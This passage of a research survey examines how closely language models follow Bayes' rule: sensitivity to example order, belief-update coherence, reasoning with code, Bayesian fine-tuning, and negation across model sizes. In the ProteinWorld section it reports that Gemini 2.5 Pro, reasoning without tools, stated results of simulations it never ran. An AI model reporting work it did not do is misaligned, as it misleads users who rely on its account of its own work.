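If order affects the predictions, the next thing to establish is how much accuracy this costs. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure it in log loss. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q^g$ over all orders. Then

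$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the extra log loss from using the model's prediction in place of the Bayesian one. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 60%, and the model gives 70% with the examples in one order and 50% in the other. The average is exactly right, so the first term on the right is zero. A user who picks one order at random still loses about 0.03 bits per prediction, and all of that is $J$.

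After 256 random zeros and ones, the extra loss of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits for a single order. The gap was 0.002 bits for the average over orders, but the comparison is rough because Chlon and colleagues measured this second gap with the divergence reversed. The model is Bayesian "in expectation" in the sense that the gap is smaller for this average than for a single order.

Such long prompts can't show that the model does more than count, because with that much data Bayesian inference and the observed frequency give nearly the same answer. They differ when data are scarce: after a single head, the observed frequency implies that tails is impossible. With only four examples, the predictions of both Qwen models tested, averaged over example order, were much closer to the Bayesian answer. Adding one to every count before computing the frequency fits the models about as well, but that rule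 is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a uniform prior.

Chlon and colleagues trace the order dependence to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. Restarting the position numbers at each example made Qwen's predictions about 21 times less variable across orders, but slightly raised its loss. Small transformers that the team trained without any positional encoding showed no order dependence. But the encoding can't be the whole explanation, because small transformers trained on coin flips with standard encodings varied far less across orders than Qwen did. Position numbers make order dependence possible, but how much a model learns seems to depend on its training text.

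Anyone who knows that the order is arbitrary can obtain the gain $J$ by averaging the model's predictions over different orders, so the model is not epistemically efficient relative to that person. On MMLU exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the solved examples gained only about 0.003 bits per question and did not clearly change accuracy. When the prompt instead contained passages of evidence in arbitrary order, the gain was 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

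### Transformers trained where the posterior is known

Failures like these leave open whether transformers can carry out exact inference. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on artificial tasks for which they could compute the posterior. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different output. After 12 pairs have been shown, the 8 remaining outputs are equally likely for any new symbol, so each should get a probability of 1/8. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such codes and the model trained on only 100,000, so it couldn't memorise them. On new codes, it put an average of 2.7% of its probability in the wrong place when a symbol appeared for the first time. On hidden Markov models with newly drawn rules, the figure was 1.8%.

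A very small transformer can come close to exact inference, even with ordinary positional encoding, when its training data have the same structure as the test. A language model's training text contains few sequences of pure coin flips and many sequences in which order matters, so the model's priors and sensitivity to order probably reflect that text more than any limit of the architecture.

Calling a model "approximately Bayesian" therefore means little without a stated prior and tolerance. Without a prior, the claim is almost empty, because any language model's next-token predictions are the conditional probabilities of some distribution over texts. With a standard prior for coin flips, some models match Bayesian predictions to within a few hundredths of a bit, but none of them meets an exact standard, because their predictions depend on the order of the flips.

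### Model size

Model size has no consistent effect on how closely learning from examples in the prompt matches Bayesian inference. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, models with more parameters learned better from examples even when their pretraining loss was the same. Their theory doesn't explain this, since it assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. But the experiments measured accuracy, which can improve without the model's probabilities getting closer to those Bayesian inference would give.

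Gupta and colleagues measured the probabilities directly in the Pythia models. Larger models had no better priors and gained no more from seeing coin flips, and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, was mostly worse than the smaller ones. Chlon and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5, both post-trained. The table gives the extra log loss, in bits, relative to the Bayesian prediction. In the last four rows, the model had to predict a digit from one or two others after seeing examples that roughly followed a linear rule.

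| Task | Examples in prompt | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 256 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Four symbols | 256 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Linear rule, one input | 25 | 0.388 | 0.309 |
| Linear rule, one input | 100 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Linear rule, two inputs | 25 | 0.669 | 0.761 |
| Linear rule, two inputs | 100 | 0.318 | 0.325 |

The larger model was nearly twice as close on simple counting but slightly worse on most of the linear tasks. Adding examples helped far more than adding parameters.

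Comparisons between model generations are harder to interpret. In Falck and colleagues' coin test, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. The two newer models had gone through post-training, which the researchers suggest as a possible cause. Arora and colleagues found that the larger the model, the more slowly supervised fine-tuning shifted its priors, so suppressing a task in a larger model took more fine-tuning.

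These studies measured the probabilities given by models that answer immediately, and most of those models are now several generations old. A recent model can write out Bayes' rule and do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate the rule when they revise beliefs about competing hypotheses in context, but come much closer to following it when they can reason at length and run code.

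## Do larger models revise their beliefs more nearly as Bayes' rule requires?

Larger base models follow Bayes' rule more closely than smaller ones when they revise their credences. But even the larger models in the main comparison typically revise them by less than half as much as the rule requires. Reasoning before answering has made a bigger difference than size, at least on problems where researchers can compute the exact posterior.

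We can calculate how far a flip of a biased coin should shift a belief, but we have no such formula for most evidence. For example, if someone says they like reading "social observers", that should favour Jane Austen over William Shakespeare as their favourite author, but nobody can say by exactly how much. Researchers can still check whether a model's own probabilities are consistent with each other.

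### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, built a measure of this fit, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). For two candidate answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}.$$

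The left side is the change in the log odds between the two answers, and the right side is the log likelihood ratio. Comparing answers in pairs means that nobody has to list every possible author. The researchers read each quantity from token probabilities, using a separate prompt for each:

- For the prior, the prompt ends with "My favourite author is", and they read the probabilities of the two names.
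- For the likelihood, the prompt already names the favourite author, and they read the probability that the text goes on to mention social observers.
- For the posterior, the prompt mentions social observers first, and they read the probabilities of the names again.

Suppose a model initially assigns Austen twice as much probability as Shakespeare, and assigns the remark about social observers six times as much probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The odds after the evidence should then be 12 to 1. If the model's odds on the third prompt are only 4 to 1, the expected update in log-odds is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ and the observed one is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is in the right direction but only 39% as large as it should be.

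The BCC is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such cases. The cases come from ten categories, each with at least five candidate answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening remarks, all written by GPT-4o. Because the test uses only the model's own probabilities, a model with very inaccurate beliefs about Austen's readers could still get a perfect score.

Imran and colleagues tested base models from five families. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each. The update gradient is the slope of a line fitted to observed updates plotted against expected updates. A perfect Bayesian would have a gradient of 1.

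| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74.3% → 75.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.2 → 12.0 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 63.7% → 73.7% |

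Across all the models tested, the BCC correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters at 0.906. Models from the same family share training data and design, so this correlation rests on fewer independent observations than there are models. The Pythia results best isolate the effect of size, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text.

Imran and colleagues also followed four Pythia models through training. The BCC tended to rise with the number of training steps, but the trend was not statistically significant. They don't know whether this is only because they had so few models. A trend would also be hard to detect if most of the improvement came early, as it did for calibration on ordinary text.

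### A high correlation with small updates

The BCC is a correlation, so multiplying every observed update by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. A model that always moved 40% of the required distance would have a perfect BCC of 1. The gradient measures this shortfall. If a model starts undecided between two answers and the evidence favours one of them by 9 to 1, Bayes' rule requires a credence of 90%. With the smaller Llama model's gradient, the credence would rise only to about 70%, and with the larger model's, to about 73%.

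All the models had gradients below 1, and Imran and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The gradient was lower for evidence to which the models gave a lower probability. The way they measured the likelihoods may partly explain these results. Some pieces of evidence are long sentences, whose probability is a product of many factors, and each factor can differ between two prompts for reasons that have little to do with the author. This random variation in the expected updates flattens the fitted line, even if the model makes full use of the sentence's meaning. The true gradients may therefore be closer to 1 than the measured ones.

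### Error or correlation?

An earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) concluded the opposite, that larger models are less Bayesian. It used the average squared difference between expected and observed updates instead of the correlation between them.

The researchers then noticed a flaw in this measure. A model that gives every token the same probability has an error of zero although it has learned nothing, because its likelihoods imply no update and it makes none. More generally, the error tends to be larger for models whose likelihoods imply larger updates. Suppose a small model's likelihoods imply an update of 1 unit after a sentence, and the model updates by 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25. A larger model might use more of the information in the same sentence, so that its likelihoods imply an update of 3, and update by 2. Its squared error is 1,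 four times as large, although it made two-thirds of the implied update instead of half.

Changing the measure after an unexpected result normally weakens a finding, but here the original measure's flaw is a mathematical fact. The gradient also gives the finding some independent support, since it rises with model size in four of the five families in the table. The correlation has its own limitation, so it is safest to read it alongside the gradient.

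The dispute also affects an older finding. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on other consistency checks. According to Imran and colleagues, the explanation offered at the time was the "reversal curse", the tendency of models that have learned "A is B" to fail at "B is A". They object that the reversal curse should have worsened their own results too, and suspect that an error-based measure hid the improvement. Rescoring the old answers with a correlation would test this. The two GPT models had also been post-trained, which could have offset a gain from scale.

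### Post-trained models

Imran and colleagues tested no post-trained models, leaving them for future work. The closest comparison is in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), which adapts the BCC to games. In one game, a model repeatedly plays an opponent of one of two types, and the prompt gives each type's probability of choosing each action. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, every A should double the odds of the first type. The expected update therefore comes from the probabilities in the prompt instead of the model's own likelihoods.

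The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated those beliefs with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the opponent's type from a model's internal state. The probed beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B moved by about the right amount in the early rounds but too little later, and their BCC fell below half its initial value by round 10. Part of the decline may come from the probe, which might be less accurate on long histories than on short ones.

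The main tests used post-trained models, but Sobotka and colleagues report that the base versions behaved similarly, with similar numbers in most cases. This suggests that post-training does not cause the under-updating in these games. It is weaker evidence about token probabilities and stated confidence, which post-training can distort even when the model's internal state still carries the information.

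In poker, too, a model relied too little on its opponent's behaviour. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 estimates by Llama 3.1 70B with two references, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The estimates were closer to the reference that ignored the actions. The difference was clear but small, at 0.014 on a distance measure that is zero for identical distributions.

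Larger post-trained models can also move too far. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per turn, to seven post-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each flip, it measured the token probability that the model gave to heads on the next one. For comparison, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would give heads 74.5% after seeing 75 heads in 100 flips. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, but their probabilities frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%.

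The wording of the test may explain some of this overshoot. The models had to predict the next flip, and post-training that rewards correct answers pushes a model towards always naming the more likely side, even if it has estimated the coin's bias accurately. Asking for the bias as a number would help to distinguish this tendency from an error in the estimate.

Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap between inference and prediction in a task with film ratings. The models had to work out which of four types a user belonged to and then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at recognising the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

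*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a different error. It estimated the beliefs of reasoning models as they searched for good experimental conditions. One test compared how much the beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average, but they can differ by chance. A credence that goes from 50% to 90% and back, for example, has moved a lot with no net reduction in uncertainty. The models seemed to overwrite most of their prior knowledge at the first step, and their later updates were better calibrated. Language models therefore don't always under-update, and an observer would need to know the task and the model before correcting for under-updating.

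### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

The strongest evidence on reasoning comes from two tasks designed by Filbry and colleagues. One is Twenty Questions, with 40 animals as targets. The model asks yes-or-no questions and revises a list of candidate animals as the game goes on. After each answer, it rates how well every candidate fits the answers so far, and the researchers scale the ratings to sum to one. Because nobody can write down a true likelihood for every possible question about every animal, the researchers build the reference posterior from the model's own probabilities for each answer, starting from equal priors. Like the BCC, this tests whether the model is consistent with itself.

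The other task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer from outside the model. The researchers generated five fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six available experiments, and invented all the names so that the model couldn't rely on biology it had memorised. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of hidden attributes $a$ in each class $\theta$, and the probability of each result $y$ of an experiment $\xi$ given those attributes. To update, the model needs the likelihood

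$$p(y \mid \theta, \xi) = \int p(y \mid a, \xi)\, p(a \mid \theta)\, da.$$

This integral has an exact formula in the simple version but not in the hard version, where the practical solution is to simulate many random cases. Each run lasts six experiments.

Filbry and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the model's. This measure heavily penalizes a model for giving zero probability to a class that is still possible. The researchers replace each zero with one in a million, so if the exact posterior gives a class 10% and the model gives it zero, that class alone adds about 1.15 to the divergence.

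Without reasoning, all five open models tested drifted far from the reference after a few experiments in both tasks. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing. With reasoning, the newer models' divergence in the simple version stayed close to zero however many experiments they had seen. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic. In Twenty Questions, reasoning helped all three models that support it, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

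With reasoning alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the integral in the hard version had no exact solution, but it made overly crude approximations or reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its divergence fell close to zero.

These experiments compare models of different ages and designs, so they can't isolate the effect of size. They also test something narrower than everyday belief revision. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplies every probability and the model only has to combine them, whereas a doctor or historian usually has to judge first how strong the evidence is.

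### The cost of a bad update

A wrong belief can also lead to a badly chosen next experiment. The standard Bayesian approach is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y, \xi)\bigr],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose four animals are equally likely. A question that divides them two against two gains 1 bit of information. But if a player has wrongly become 97% sure of the horse and gives the others 1% each, the most informative question by the player's own lights is "Is it a horse?" That question really gains only 0.81 bits.

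To measure how far models fall short in practice, Filbry and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the true answer with that given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Without reasoning, every model ended more than 30 percentage points below the program in both tasks. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models ended up giving the right animal almost no probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemini matched it in the hard version when allowed to run code.

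This gap may arise both because the model chooses worse experiments and because it learns less from their results. Reasoning may help more with learning from results. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that extended reasoning greatly improved how models drew conclusions from evidence, but only modestly improved how they chose what evidence to collect.

### When Bayes' rule gives worse answers

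A model that follows Bayes' rule exactly will still go wrong if its likelihoods are wrong. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence and measured how far each departs from Bayes' rule, a distance it calls the information processing gap. Filbry and colleagues describe the method as multiplying the model's own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, then comparing the result with the posterior the model gives. Some of the ways of updating were nearly Bayesian, while others looked more like learned rules of thumb, which often did better on the actual tasks.

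Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world. This could make a smaller update more accurate. Suppose, for example, that a model considers two symptoms, each four times as likely under flu as under a cold, and treats them as independent. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for flu. If the second symptom almost always accompanies the first, it adds hardly any information, and the right answer is closer to 4 to 1, or 80%. A model that moved half as far in log odds as its own likelihoods require would get 80%.

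So under-updating is clearly incoherent, but forcing a model that under-updates to obey Bayes' rule could make its predictions worse. To show that the model is inefficient, an observer would have to compare its credences with actual outcomes.

### Training a model to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, later examined what these models learned. In the task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and how much the user cares about each feature is fixed but hidden from the assistant. After every round,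 the assistant sees which flight the user preferred and can revise its beliefs about the user's preferences.

One version of the model was trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, and another on the flights the user preferred. For Gemma 2 9B, the first version matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time on new conversations, and the second 69%. The original model was close to the chance rate of 33%. This comparison favours the first version, because that version was trained on recommendations from the same program.

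Imitating a fallible program works better than learning from the right answers, likely in part because the user's choice in the early rounds depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer. The program's recommendation depends only on evidence that the model is also given, so it is easier to learn from a limited number of examples.

The imitator also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, while the other version gave them 48% and 26%. Probes recovered the program's beliefs about the user more accurately from the imitator's internal state than from the other version's. Inserting those beliefs into the other version improved its recommendations, though not to the imitator's level. But both versions put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did, as might be expected after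 training on single choices.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also shuffled the order of the earlier rounds, which made no significant difference to either trained version. Models can therefore avoid the sensitivity to order that others show with coin flips. Replacing three of the user's choices with random ones reduced agreement with the program. All four test sets concern flights, however, so the results show robustness within one task but not whether the skill transfers to a new one.

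## Do larger models handle negation better?

In current model families, larger models usually handle negation better than smaller ones, but the first studies to vary size found the opposite. When "not" is added to a question, a model should avoid the answer to the original question. Many models from 2020 to 2022 gave that answer anyway, and larger ones did so more often. Better prompts and later training reversed the trend, though unusual wordings still cause many errors.

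### A trend in the wrong direction

Early tests used masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Kassner and Schütze found in 2020 that these models completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" similarly. They concluded that pretraining alone does not teach negation sufficiently, according to *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Later studies found that some masked models respond to "not" given enough context.

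In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested GPT-3 and OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on nine sets of questions and unfinished texts. Each item came with an ordinary instruction, such as "Generate the correct answer", and a reversed one, such as "Generate the incorrect answer". Larger models did better on the ordinary instructions and worse on the reversed ones, so the average of the two scores stayed near 50%. A model that ignored the reversal would average 50% on two-option items, because it would pick the same option both times and be right exactly once.

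Three 13-year-olds who took some of the same tests beat the best method by 31 percentage points on this average. Fine-tuning small OPT models on reversed instructions raised their scores on those instructions but lowered them on ordinary ones by about as much. Jang and colleagues suspected that negated text is too rare in the training data, and that large models treat the negating word as a mistake. But most of their reversed instructions use "incorrect" or "inappropriate" rather than "not", so the study tested whether a model will give a wrong answer on request, which is only one form of negation.

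### Why scores fall and then rise

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, built a test called NeQA from questions with two options. Many come from the data of Kassner and Schütze, including "Birds cannot", with the options "fly" and "Ulster". The researchers split the task into answering the original question and registering the negation. If a model would answer the original question correctly with probability $p$ and registers the "not" with probability $q$, its accuracy on the negated question is

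$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The model can answer a negated question correctly in two ways. It can get the original question right and apply the "not", or it can fail at both, so the errors cancel. Let $p$ be the chance that it gets the original question right and $q$ the chance that it applies the "not". Raising $p$ lowers accuracy when $q$ is below 50% and raises it when $q$ is above 50%. For example, if $q$ is fixed at 5%, raising $p$ from 55% to 95% lowers accuracy from 45.5% to 9.5%. If $q$ is 95%, the same change raises accuracy from 54.5% to 90.5%.

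When both abilities grow with size but $q$ starts late, the result is a U-shaped curve, as in this invented family of models:

| Model | Answers the original question ($p$) | Registers the "not" ($q$) | Accuracy on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 55% | 5% | 45.5% |
| Small | 75% | 10% | 30% |
| Large | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Largest | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

The score can start to recover before $q$ reaches one half, because a higher $q$ raises the score of any model that answers the original questions better than chance.

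To estimate $q$, Zhang and colleagues asked models whether a sentence and its negation were the same or different. Guessing gives 50%, which corresponds to $q = 0$, and a perfect score corresponds to $q = 1$. The largest GPT-3 model answered 76% of the original questions correctly and told the sentences apart 53% of the time, so $q$ was about 6%. The formula then predicts 27% accuracy on the negated questions, but the model scored 33%.

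The formula does worse on a later model, text-davinci-003, which answered 95% of the original questions correctly and told 99% of the sentence pairs apart. The formula predicts 93% accuracy on the negated questions, but the model scored 71%. Noticing a "not" when asked about it is apparently easier than acting on it while answering another question. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to explain the shape of the curves and don't claim it predicts exact scores.

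### What moved the turning point

Zhang and colleagues could change the shape of the curve without changing the models. The table gives the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models on 100 negated questions.

| Prompt | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54% | 54% | 36% | 33% |
| With a hint about negation | 55% | 47% | 35% | 51% |
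| With solved examples | 51% | 55% | 51% | 22% |
| With examples that reason step by step | 48% | 48% | 53% | 65% |

The hint told the model to choose the wrong answer to the original question whenever the question contained a negation. The reasoning examples showed the model how to answer the question without the "not" and then choose the other option. Examples without reasoning made the largest model worse, and reversing its answers would have given the correct answer 78% of the time. The model was therefore far from epistemically efficient relative to anyone who knew its record.

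These scores have a standard error of up to 5 points. The fall from 54% to 33% is clear, but some of the smaller trends are not. Zhang and colleagues classify the Jurassic models' scores as rising when the prompt includes reasoning examples, although the scores were 49%, 53% and 51%. They also drew the 100 questions from groups where accuracy on the original questions rose clearly with model size. By their formula, this selection makes the fall on negated questions steeper than it would be on a typical set.

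Post-training helped, but not reliably in its first versions. Jang and colleagues found that InstructGPT and T0, two early families of models trained to follow instructions, also got worse on reversed instructions as they grew. When given only the NeQA questions, the first instruction-tuned davinci model scored 31%, no better than the original GPT-3. The next two versions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 56% and 71%, and both reached 98% when given reasoning examples. OpenAI had derived text-davinci-002 from a model for code and added reinforcement learning in text-davinci-003, but did not disclose the size of either. The upturn on the right of this curve therefore can't be attributed to size.

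A small experiment shows that training data can also move the turning point. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is bad". When 0.01% of the reviews had the negated form, larger models did worse on negated test sentences. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1% larger models did better. Training for three passes through the data instead of one had a similar effect to adding negated sentences. This supports the suspicion that negation is too rare in the training data, and suggests that a modest increase could be enough.

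### When "not" has too little effect

A model can respond to negation too weakly for accuracy to show it. Michaelov and Bergen found that larger models were worse at understanding "few". After a phrase such as "Few postmen carry", the larger models more strongly preferred the typical word "mail" to the odd word "oil". Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, removed the quantifier and got almost the same curve, so the test had mostly measured how well the models knew what postmen carry. Gupta then kept the final word the same and checked whether its probability changed in the right direction between "most" and "few". Larger models did better on this measure, but the best reached only about 61%.

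Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for negation in six open models, using pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one in 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95–98% of the pairs, adding "not" shifted the relative probability of the two answers in the right direction.

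Both results make sense if negation shifts the probabilities too little. Suppose a model gives "Madrid" 20 times the probability of "Paris" as the capital of Spain, and adding "not" divides those odds by ten. "Madrid" is still twice as probable. A model that is better at geography might start at 200 to 1, and the same tenfold reduction would leave it at 20 to 1. A larger model can thus do worse on negated questions without being less sensitive to negation.

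The shift is probably too small because other parts of the network counteract it. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention components in the middle and late layers, which promote words that are often associated with the negated concept. Blocking these components at whichever layer worked best for each model raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%.

### Recent models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" For questions that a model had answered correctly without the "not", they counted how often it gave the same answer when the "not" was added.

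| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |

Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models handle negation better, reversing the old trend. But newer and more capable models are not always better, since both commercial models repeated themselves more often than Gemma 3 27B. The comparison is imperfect because each model was tested on a different set of questions, the ones it had answered correctly.

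These are also strange questions, and a chatbot that replies "Madrid" may have treated the "not" as a typing error. But that can't fully explain the failures, because the results also depend on which answer the model would otherwise give. Models tend to fall back on a default alternative, such as "Paris" for capitals. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53% of the time when the default was permissible and 34% when it was the answer to avoid. The model also repeated its original answer more often when it was more confident in it, as expected if the "not" has only a limited effect. Yoon and colleagues took failed cases and doubled the changes that the "not" had caused in selected neurons, and the model stopped giving the original answer in 41% of those cases.

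Targeted training removes much of the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident in its original answer. On five question sets not used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%, while the model's average score on general tests fell by less than half a point. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the share about as much, but the model relied on a few stock alternatives and became even more likely to repeat the original answer when it had rated that answer most likely.

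### Affirming a statement and its denial

A model can also contradict itself by saying yes to both a statement and its denial. This is the yes-or-no version of giving an event and its complement probabilities that sum to more than one. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. In a typical prompt, they told the model that Savir is probably going to be at a party, then asked either "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" or "Is it false that Savir might be at the party?"

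If a model answers yes to a statement in a share $a$ of cases and no to its denial in a share $b$, it must contradict itself in at least a share $|a-b|$ of the pairs. The table applies this bound to the Qwen3 models on conclusions that follow from the premise.

| Parameters | Yes to the statement | No to the denial | Minimum share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99.7% | 16.0% | 83.7%, affirming both |
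| 1.7 billion | 83.5% | 28.6% | 54.9%, affirming both |
| 4 billion | 46.7% | 69.9% | 23.2%, rejecting both |
| 8 billion | 92.5% | 41.0% | 51.5%, affirming both |
| 14 billion | 47.2% | 81.3% | 34.1%, rejecting both |
| 32 billion | 81.3% | 70.8% | 10.5%, affirming both |

The smallest model answers "yes" to almost everything, and the largest is much more consistent. Between them, some models are biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". The true shares of contradictions may be higher than those measured.

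Hasan and colleagues conclude that only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. They measure each model's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer is yes and where it is no, then take the lower of the two. This is too harsh on the stronger models, for two reasons. First, some questions are about conclusions that don't follow from the premise. Given that Savir might be at the party, the answer key has "yes" for "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But the premise leaves this open, so "no" is defensible. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% when asked instead whether drawing the conclusion was valid or invalid, which removes this problem.

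Some negated questions are also ambiguous. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" invites the listener to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" but 18% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid", while several of the smallest models scored about the same on both. Because 18% is far below chance, it suggests that Sonnet consistently treated the "not correct" and "not valid" questions as requests for agreement.

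Nested negation is harder to judge from these results. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that understanding a negation means recognising the negating word and working out which part of the sentence it covers. The second step matters more when a sentence contains several negations. Hasan and colleagues include one inference with a double negative but pool it with the others in their main results. They also cite a 2026 study by Elkins and Chun, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

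The best of these models therefore now almost never ignore a negative when the question is clear, even without extended reasoning. Small models still do, and the error also persists in open questions where the negative rules out a strongly preferred answer. Testing the same recent models on those open questions with reasoning on and off would show whether they can fix the error by working through the two steps that older models needed in the prompt.

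### Extrapolating from a few sizes

A straight line fitted to the four GPT-3 scores on NeQA's bare questions, against the logarithm of model size, predicts a score of about 22% for a model with ten times the parameters of the largest. OpenAI's later models scored 56% and 71%. The falling scores did not indicate this improvement because, while $q$ is near zero, accuracy is close to $1-p$, which depends only on how well a model answers ordinary questions.

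Testing the two abilities separately would not have given much warning either. In the instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, accuracy at telling a sentence from its negation went from 49% to 50% to 51%, then jumped to 95% in text-davinci-002. Probabilities were more informative than accuracy when Zhou and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through pretraining. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then rose again and leveled off, but early in pretraining the word "not" was already shifting its probabilities in the right direction.

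Rising trends need the same caution. Yoon and colleagues used six question sets. On the one about invented family relationships, Gemma 3 changed its answer 66% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 50% with 12 billion and 70% with 27 billion. A test of only two of these sizes could have shown a fall, a steep rise or almost no change, depending on which two.

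## Do larger models answer reworded questions the same way?

Larger models usually answer reworded questions more consistently than smaller models from the same family, but there are exceptions, and the result depends on what researchers measure. Paraphrasing a question keeps its meaning, so a consistent model should give the same answer with the same probability.

### Answers, accuracy and probabilities

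Studies of "prompt sensitivity" measure different effects of rewording questions. Some check whether the model's answer to a question changes, some whether its accuracy over a whole test changes, and others whether its probabilities change.

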